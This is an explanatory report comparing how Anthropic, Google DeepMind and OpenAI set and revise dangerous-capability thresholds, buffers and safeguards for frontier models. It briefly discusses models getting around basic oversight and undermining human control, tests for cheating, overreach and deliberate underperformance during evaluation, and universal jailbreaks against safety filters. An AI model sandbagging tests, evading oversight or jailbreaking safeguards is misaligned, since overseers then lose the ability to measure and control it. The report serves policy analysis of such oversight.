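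However, the old policy was never as precise as this suggests. It had no worked-out tests for biological weapons, and it let the company decide after the fact that a test had been too cautious. The post's author made a similar point in replying to SaferAI's claim, while agreeing that the new version was vaguer. The new policy also improved on the old one by making Anthropic responsible for showing that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under the old rules, training could have continued if a badly designed test failed to trip.

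Anthropic was probably right that it couldn't measure a 6x buffer, and keeping a number its staff could not test against would have been misleading. But it could have kept a cruder rule, such as a fixed number of points below the limit on each test, or a shorter interval for models near a threshold. It did adopt a weak form of the shorter interval, under which the Responsible Scaling Officer "may choose" to allow a model only just below a threshold less than the usual 4x of further training before the stronger safeguards were ready.

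The 6x figure had also made it easier to identify when Anthropic fell short of its policy. Because the policy specified a 6x buffer, the company could report that one set of tests had not been designed to establish it. Under the 2024 wording, the same tests could have supported a finding that the model was "sufficiently" far below the threshold, in which case there would have been no lapse to report.

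## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and tracked capability levels

Google DeepMind no longer ties its tests to compute, but it has kept separate warning levels below its limits. It calls the warning levels alert thresholds and still calls the limits Critical Capability Levels. At least four Gemini models have reached an alert threshold since early 2025, and Google eventually judged all four to be below the Critical Capability Level. In one case, it changed the threshold soon after a model reached it.

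### How an alert works

Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, sets critical levels for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and AI that speeds up or automates AI research. To set a level, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum abilities it would need. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale".

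Google looks for these abilities with early warning evaluations, tests built around particular threats. It runs a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. When it updates the model, staff check whether the new version has improved enough to undermine the earlier conclusion, and they repeat the full assessment only if it has. They may skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers if Google's internal reviewers accept the remaining risk.

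The alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google's glossary places it "marginally earlier" than the critical level and gives no number. In version 2.0, Google attached each alert threshold to a set of evaluations. Under version 3.1, the threshold may also draw on expert opinion and other information, so it need not be a test score.

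The definition does imply a rule for how high an alert threshold can safely be. If *L* is the limit, *g* the most a model could gain before the next assessment and *e* the allowance for measurement error, the alert threshold *A* must satisfy

*A* ≤ *L* − *g* − *e*

The invented biology test has a limit of 80%. If models gain up to eight points between assessments and sampling error is six points, the alert threshold can be no higher than 66%.

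When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and analyses the risk, with outside experts "as needed". It then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on safeguards such as tighter security for the model's weights, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring users for misuse. The framework sets no deadline for these steps. An alert does not block a release, because Google treats models below the critical level as acceptable to deploy.

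If the model has reached the critical level, Google must also review the residual risk. Staff consider how easily attackers could bypass the safeguards, how widely the company will release the model, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what rivals' models already offer. They write a safety case, and the "appropriate governance function" must accept the risk before release. For the three misuse dangers, this review covers only release outside Google, so the company can keep developing the model and using it internally.

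Google doesn't identify that governance function. An outside reviewer complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the framework leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release, and what happens when internal teams disagree. Without those details, an employee who thinks an alert deserves a stronger response has no published rule to cite.

### Tracked Capability Levels

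Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels. Google wanted to spot "less extreme risks sooner", according to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a post it updated when the new version came out.

Alert thresholds and tracked capability levels both lie below critical levels. Reaching an alert threshold means that a model may soon be able to contribute to severe harm, while reaching a tracked level means that it could already contribute to a smaller harm. Google therefore applies safeguards and reviews the residual risk at a tracked level, but it requires a safety case only at a critical level.

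Google DeepMind has two tracked capability levels, one of which covers CBRN. A model reaches the CBRN tracked level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The CBRN critical level covers the same people and scenarios, but for severe harm. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe". If an attack that injured 50 people counted as significant and one that killed 5,000 counted as severe, testers would have to decide how to classify the attacks in between. The outside reviewer asked Google to explain the distinction.

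The other tracked level covers stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to discover and use facts about where the model is running. A model reaches the level if, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then reviews the risk periodically, including from sensitive internal uses such as having the model build security systems. It may start monitoring the model's written reasoning in those uses.

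The outside reviewer called this definition notably vague and could not tell which tests would decide whether a model meets it, but suggested that this may be the most important tracked level to get right. The definition is still firmer than the approach in version 3.0, where Google treated misalignment as an exploratory subject and set no rules for accepting or rejecting the risk.

Google has not set a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, and it defines alert thresholds only for critical levels. Its early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to a tracked level, but the framework has no separate threshold for when staff should start preparing for one.

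### Gemini 2.5 sets off two alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold, was also the subject of a dispute about late reporting. On 9 April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests), apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international meetings. A spokesperson replied, as they had a week earlier, that Google had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming".

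Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April. It said that a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon" and that the full technical report would wait until the 2.5 series was generally available. The tests may well have been thorough, as the spokesperson maintained, but people were already using the model and nobody outside Google could check whether it had come near a critical level.

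The next alert came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran its full assessment because the model was much stronger than earlier ones. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025), the model still met the cyber alert threshold and also reached the CBRN threshold.

For the CBRN assessment, Google used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as laboratory protocols and virology, and Deep Think scored higher than the best previous Gemini model on every set. Experts also graded Deep Think's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some answers were more precise and potentially more usable than those of earlier models. Specialists then tried to extract dangerous help from the model directly and found that it gave real help at some stages of some attack routes,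 but that gaps remained.

Google could not yet tell whether Deep Think had reached the critical level, but released it with additional safeguards. These included measures to stop dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse and the power to close accounts. Google tested how well the safeguards withstood attempts to bypass them and wrote an internal safety case. It also noted that its protection for the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level. Google therefore mostly treated the model as though it might have reached that level, a form of precautionary classification.

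The cyber response was milder. Google reported that it had deployed safeguards and was testing more often. Deep Think had solved 17 of 28 medium challenges and 4 of 12 hard ones in the company's "key skills" hacking benchmark. In separate tests of autonomous hacking, it solved all 13 medium challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones. The card's results table lists these scores but not the one that triggers the alert.

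### Gemini 3 and the vanishing CBRN alert

Google rewrote its framework between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. It published version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and assessed Gemini 3 Pro under it that November.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company interprets hacking scores. Google staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. For each attack, only one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost and how much of it AI could automate. As an invented example, if an attack costs $1 million and a model can automate half of a $400,000 phase, the cost of the attack falls to about $800,000.

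Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, which left almost no room to measure further improvement. Google had also written 13 newer challenges, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. Google concluded that the model met the alert threshold but was below the critical level.

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard key-skills hacking challenges solved | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
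| Situational awareness challenges solved | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth challenges solved | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Cyber alert threshold | Met | Met |
| CBRN alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |

The last row is surprising because Gemini 3 Pro was not generally weaker at biology. It did significantly better on a set of laboratory biology tests, with a notable gain over Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

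Google gave two reasons for the different result. It had completed its analysis of Deep Think and found that the model had not reached the critical level. It had also redefined that level. The old critical level applied to a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced person with scientific protocols, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties. The new one applied to a model whose help would add expected harm on a severe scale in specified scenarios. Google called the new framework "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

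Evidence supported the lower rating. Experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time on information already available online. Outside testers reported that it gave minimal help to people with little technical training and sometimes made them do worse. Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did physical laboratory work with either AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the internet alone. Such a trial resembles the real danger much more closely than a multiple-choice test does.

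Google ran its full CBRN assessment on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one, after checks had found no material change in ability. It referred to the outside CBRN testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't judge how much their tests are worth. The AI Agent Index, a survey of what developers disclose about their AI agents, had noted the same omission with Gemini 2.5, for which Google mentioned outside testers of its Gemini app without naming them.

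Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a passage of the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that comments on technology companies' documents. It was the fourth model in a row on this list to reach the alert threshold.

### Gemini 4 Argon

In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (July 2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that if Google found a model reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, "then we would not be launching". She added that this had not yet happened.

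Google first released Gemini 4 Argon, its next major model, to a selected group of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world. Attackers could use the same capability to find such flaws. Google guarded against misuse in this group by choosing who got access, because the usual refusals would also have blocked legitimate security work.

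Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, in contrast to the missing model card of April 2025. Google assessed the model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN and loss of control, and checked it for cheating and overreach. It also examined whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which could keep a dangerous model below an alert threshold.

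Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of the whole process. This bears directly on the lower of its two critical levels for AI research, which a model reaches only once Google or others have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. An alert threshold is especially important for a limit of this kind, because the limit is reached only after the acceleration has happened and so gives no advance notice.

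### Can Google move an alert threshold after a model reaches it?

Under version 3.1, Google may respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold to keep the safety buffer "appropriate", if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still "distant" from the critical level. The update would presumably raise the threshold, since there would be little reason to lower one that had just been triggered too early, though the clause doesn't use the word "raise".

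This option was new. Earlier versions let Google adjust alert thresholds when progress was so fast that the buffer was no longer adequate, which is a reason to lower them. For a model that set off an alert while "quite distant" from the critical level, version 3.0 suggested additional assessments to show when stronger safeguards were needed. The list of changes in version 3.1 doesn't mention the new option separately, only "more detail on our risk management process".

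There is a good case for the clause because Google has to set its first alert thresholds with little evidence of how test scores relate to real harm, and some of them will be wrong. If a threshold is too low, every new model sets it off, experts spend weeks on models that pose little danger, and staff learn to expect a harmless result. The glossary supports this reading because it places the threshold "marginally" below the critical level, so a threshold that goes off for a model far from that level is in the wrong place.

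Google decides what "distant" means after it has seen the result, when it may have a product waiting for release. Suppose a model scores 68% on the invented biology test, where the alert threshold is 65% and the limit is 80%. The company studies the model, decides it is harmless and raises the threshold to 75%. The next model scores 74% and sets off no alert. The one after that scores 82%, eight points higher and over the limit. Even if the company was right about the first model, it lost the warning it needed, because the rate of progress and the measurement error allowed a threshold of at most 66%.

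The cyber record partly supports recalibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold, and three more models reached it without reaching the critical level. Deep Think solved a third of the hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them, so the original buffer was evidently larger than "marginal". Yet Google kept reporting the alert and maintained its safeguards. It also wrote harder challenges, which showed how much further a model had to go. This achieved much of what raising the threshold would have, without removing the earlier warning.

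The CBRN record reflects less well on Google. After a model reached the threshold, Google changed it by rewriting the framework, seven months before the clause existed. A successor with some better scores then came in below the new threshold. It is also hard to call the Deep Think result a false alarm. An alert is supposed to go off before a model reaches the critical level, and this model was not far from that level, since Google at first couldn't rule out that it had reached it.

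However, Google did not use the change to drop its protections. It kept CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, although the model was officially below the alert threshold. These safeguards were voluntary, because the framework no longer required a response to an alert. The CBRN tracked level may have restored some of that requirement in April 2026 by requiring safeguards for harms that fell below version 3.0's sharper definition of severe.

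When Google explained the change, it did not report whether Deep Think reaches the new CBRN threshold, a result that would have settled much of the doubt. If Deep Think had fallen below the threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro did, outsiders would have known that the threshold had moved, and if it had still been above, they would have known that Gemini 3 Pro was less dangerous by the new measure.

The same test would work for any future use of the clause. Google could publish the old and new thresholds, apply both to the model that set off the alert, and have someone outside the product team approve the change. Anthropic's first policy let the company rewrite a test that proved too cautious, but only with the board's approval, while Google's framework doesn't name an approver.

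## Anthropic's early safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, with stricter safeguards than it had put on any earlier model. Anthropic could no longer show through testing that the model was safely below its threshold for help with weapons. Under its policy, that was reason enough for the safeguards, even though it had not shown that the model needed them. Google did much the same with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that August, and OpenAI also made similar precautionary decisions.

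### The weapons threshold

By 2025 Anthropic used its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to name sets of safeguards, no longer kinds of model. All its models before Claude Opus 4 ran under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter ASL-3 standard. Its deployment safeguards must hold up against people who persistently try to misuse the model. Its security safeguards must give the weights strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but need not stop governments that single out Anthropic.

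A model reaches Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, and needs ASL-3 safeguards, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic measures this help against what people could do with 2023 tools, so the baseline doesn't rise as rival chatbots improve. The next threshold, CBRN-4, concerns substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

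According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the October 2024 rule also requires the higher standard for a model that the company has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below. But it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons, so soon after its launch Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 for the next top model regardless of test results, which gave the company time to build the safeguards.

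### Rule-out tests and the attack-planning trial

Most of the tests in Anthropic's system card for the new models were rule-out tests. These can show that a model is below a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that the model is above it. Rule-in tests can establish that, but they have a higher bar for success, are much harder to run and usually need human volunteers.

A rule-out test provides stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass the test. A failure would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 1.4%, nearly ruling it out, while a pass would raise it only to 15%. After a pass, the company would know little more than before about whether the model is dangerous, but it would have lost its main argument that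 the model is safe.

The most informative test of Opus 4 was a trial in which participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

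| | Average score | Uplift (score divided by the control group's) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's line for acceptable risk | 70% (implied) | 2.8 or less |
| Anthropic's line for significant added risk | 125% (implied) | 5 or more |

Opus 4 was under the line for acceptable risk, and every participant made critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule the danger out. The statistics support that judgement. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had about nine people (the system card doesn't specify either), the 95% range for Opus 4's uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6, well past the line. For Sonnet 4 the top of the range is about 2.5, which is still under it. Comparing the top of the interval with the threshold, an option that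 Raman and colleagues suggest, therefore gives the same answers as Anthropic did: it released Sonnet 4, the smaller model, under ASL-2. (The Sonnet 4 result came from an earlier version that was probably less capable, so it deserves a little less trust.)

The two thresholds are harder to defend. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) could not tell where the thresholds came from. They also noticed that the upper one, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%, which is impossible if the scores stop at 100%. In that case, no model could have reached it in this trial, and the trial could have ruled out danger but not confirmed it. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that score had been 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have been exactly at the lower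 threshold of 2.8.

The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models, and reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, though it did poorly in other key parts. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. It also did better than its predecessors on long virology tasks that involved using software tools.

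Anthropic also used multiple-choice tests, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on that test in their own specialities. Ho and Berg found that models had beaten the human experts on this test and on nearly all the others that developers commonly use, but they doubted that this shows much about the real danger. In one popular test, models look for errors that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

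None of this testing involved hands-on laboratory work. Anthropic acknowledged that planning on paper is a much weaker proxy than real work, which also requires materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, or practical skill. It ran no chemical weapons tests of its own. For nuclear weapons, it relied on tests by a US government agency and never saw the detailed results.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic's rule called for stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 once the company found that its argument for the model's safety had failed. If the rule had required a rule-in result, meaning evidence that the model was dangerous, Opus 4 would have been released with the old safeguards, because nobody had shown that it was. Whether this kind of precautionary classification makes sense depends on how the harm from too little protection compares with the burden of too much.

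If *p* is the chance that the model is over the threshold, *H* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent and *C* their cost, they are worth having when

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $5 billion of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. Their expected benefit exceeds their cost at any *p* above 1%. A rule that required a *p* of 90% would leave them off even at a *p* of 50%, where the expected benefit is fifty times the cost. Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that language models let amateurs build bioweapons, but they found the danger plausible and considered Anthropic "largely justified" in acting.

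Anthropic called the step provisional and said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It never made that finding. In February 2026 it promised to keep protections at least as strong, which made the provisional measure a permanent minimum. The rule made this predictable, because each new model is more capable than the last, and a company that can't show that one model is below the threshold will rarely be able to show it for the next.

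### What the safeguards cost

The main new safeguard was a pair of filters that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that monitor users' questions and Claude's answers. Staff listed prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the filters to block the harmful ones. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's priority was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get a model to answer a series of forbidden questions. It focused on these because one leaked fact is little use to an attacker, who needs help with many difficult steps over weeks.

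Filters sometimes block legitimate biologists by mistake. Anthropic expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it set up exemptions for organisations it had vetted for legitimacy, basic security and past compliance with its rules. Running extra models alongside Claude also takes computing power, an overhead the company described only as "moderate".

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are enormous, the limit makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte a second, for example, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy, and the security team would have a good chance of noticing. By the time these controls were in place, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked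 on security or closely related jobs.

Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account by the Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite of the policy, describes how the filters take up the time of people across the company. Engineers had to fit them into the production systems and make them cheap to run. Others handled customer complaints, ruled on requests for exemptions, and made sure that the cloud companies that also sell Claude ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy of this kind, but is "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth all the effort.

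### A late change to the security standard

On 14 May 2025, eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The old version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the potential thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, defined as anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request time-limited access to them.

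Critics spotted the change within days and objected that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the new exclusion covered, and that it could be a large share of the technical staff. The exclusion also matters for attacks from outside, because criminals often get in by hacking an employee's account, and it is hard to see how Anthropic can be secure against them if it doesn't have to be secure against the employee.

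In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic explained that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than theft to lead to that. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore add little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers, and some of the critics partly accepted it. They answered that somebody might steal the model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread to anyone. They also thought theft mattered much more for a model able to automate AI research, to which the same security standard would apply.

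The timing of the change is more damaging than its substance. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model was over the threshold. If the company already met the old standard, it had no pressing need to relax it that week. If it didn't, it may have been in breach of its policy for a time. There is no proof of a breach, and the critics could think of innocent explanations, such as Anthropic having met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. But the company explained only why the lower standard was good enough, not why it made the change when it did.

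Karnofsky's later account suggests that people at Anthropic were confused about what the security standard required. Some thought the aim was to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had the lower standard in mind, and Karnofsky thinks the company probably met that even without its new limits on outgoing data. Compliance is hard to judge when colleagues can read a standard in such different ways.

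### The zone of ambiguity

The original policy assumed that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would install its own safeguards and then publicly use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In a February 2026 review of this plan, Anthropic reported that it had mostly failed to persuade them.

By then Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy to support a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic had backed a large trial in a physical laboratory to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are on sale before the results come in. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity".

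The zone begins where the developer can no longer show that a model is safe and ends where it can convince a sceptic that the model is dangerous. The 2023 plan works only if these two points are close together. Karnofsky admits to underestimating the gap. More than nine months after the ASL-3 decision, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Slow studies are less useful for showing that a model is harmless than for showing that it is dangerous. If a trial takes eight months and a company releases a model every two months, the results describe a model four releases old. A finding that the old model was dangerous would still be useful, because its successors are presumably at least as capable, but a finding that it was harmless would not show that current models are. Better laboratory trials may therefore move the upper edge of the zone, but they will rarely let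 a developer move back below the lower edge.

The ambiguity did little harm to Anthropic's own decisions, because its rule required it to act when in doubt. Other companies and governments had no such rule. A company's uncertainty about whether its own product is safe is a weak basis for asking a competitor to spend money, and an even weaker one for asking a legislature to restrain an industry.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

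The ASL-3 safeguards were practical for Anthropic to implement, but it did not expect the next set to be. The higher thresholds would have required protecting the weights against state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross those thresholds within two years. A RAND Corporation study had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". The old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. In the formula above, *C* was about to change from a filter and some staff time to a pause of perhaps several years.

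According to Karnofsky, the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed were already distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public, and there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models fell short. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. The same pressure matters for any threshold that depends on a company's own doubt, because the company must admit that doubt for the rule to work, and it has more reason to misread the test when a crossing would be more damaging.

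Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Security against state hackers is now one of the industry-wide recommendations.

Two kinds of document replace the old commitment. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, in which it explains why it thinks the benefits justify the dangers. If that case relies heavily on marginal risk (the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body set up to oversee the company's mission) must approve it. Anthropic must obtain outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers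 a model that crosses the company's AI research threshold. The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals, such as building an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in the company's bug bounty program. Anthropic grades its own progress and describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

The company defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if the careful ones stop, they let careless developers set the pace and lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Karnofsky adds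 that a company that paused while still in the zone of ambiguity would appear to be crying wolf and would help its rivals raise money and recruit.

Anthropic kept a promise to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model over the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, or if all the relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, pointed out in the second of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this leaves out the most likely case, in which a strong competitor with worse safeguards is close behind. Anthropic would presumably go ahead in that case. He also objected that no test result now blocks the release of a finished model, and that the company itself decides whether its argument for safety is strong enough.

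### Those who relied on the promise

Many critics cared less about the contents of the new policy than about how Anthropic had described the old one. In the first of the two posts, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and not for the first time. Many people had earlier understood that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and they had based major life decisions, and decisions about whether to support the company, on that understanding. Anthropic later pushed the frontier anyway. The post also includes firm statements that employees made about the pause. When a sceptic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would stop, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the sceptic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees describing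 the policy as binding the company to a mast on more than a dozen occasions. Hubinger has since maintained that his comment was about where the lines were and did not promise that they would never move.

The policy's text partly supports each side. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, while the 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, concludes that the commitments were always conditional in principle, but that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. That seems right, because a company shouldn't take credit for a binding commitment and later rely on a footnote that made it conditional.

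Hardly any of these critics wanted Anthropic to honour the old policy to the letter. Habryka called it unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it but should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. Williams and Freund viewed the new version negatively at first but warmed to it, mainly because the Risk Reports cover internal models and explain the company's decisions. They still worried that disclosing high risk in a report would alarm the public far less than a pause, and that other companies would make the same retreat without publishing such reports.

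The collective-action argument is a fair defence of dropping the commitment, though not of how Anthropic had described it. If rivals would take the place of a developer that paused, a lone pause adds little safety, and Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real. But the same argument implies that only rules binding on everyone can keep the risk low, and they found that Anthropic did less to secure such rules than its own reasoning required.

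## OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

OpenAI has twice put its stronger safeguards on a model without proof that the model needed them. It did so for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, and for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 because of the risk of hacking. OpenAI's policy left this choice to the company, whereas Anthropic's policy had required the step for Claude Opus 4. In September 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the higher of its two capability thresholds. Later that month, it shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a reason that neither threshold covers.

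### High and Critical

OpenAI rates its models under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three fields in which AI could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each field has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route.

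| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
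| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Does research at a superhuman level, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| OpenAI's response | Protect the weights, and add safeguards against severe harm before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt development until it has specified them |

Like Anthropic, OpenAI measures a model's help to biology novices against a fixed baseline, in this case the tools available in 2021.

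The second version also narrowed the framework. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research and dropped persuasion, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument "entirely unpersuasive". Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its safeguards for Critical models. The company expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model.

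### Indicative thresholds and deep dives

OpenAI tests for these abilities in two stages. Before release, it runs "scalable evaluations" on every model the framework covers. These are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous ability, and each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive". In a deep dive, specialists might try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators might test it, or researchers might run a study in a physical laboratory.

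The indicative threshold is therefore a caution threshold. A model that reaches it may be harmless, but the committee has to consider the result. In the invented biology test, the indicative threshold would correspond to the alert score of 65%, and High would be the ability that the 80% limit was meant to capture. However, OpenAI has not committed to a safety buffer. Its definition would also allow it to set the indicative threshold at the score it expects from a High model, which would leave no buffer.

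OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision and high recall. Recall is the share of dangerous models that a test flags, and precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous. Suppose four of 20 models are dangerous. A threshold of 65% flags eight models, including all four dangerous ones, so recall is 100% and precision is 50%. Raising the threshold to 75% flags four models, three of them dangerous. Precision rises to 75%, but the test misses one dangerous model. The first stage should favour recall, because a deep dive can clear a model that was wrongly flagged, but a model that isn't flagged is unlikely to get a deep dive.

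To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the capabilities people might later get from the model. It also promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal rating.

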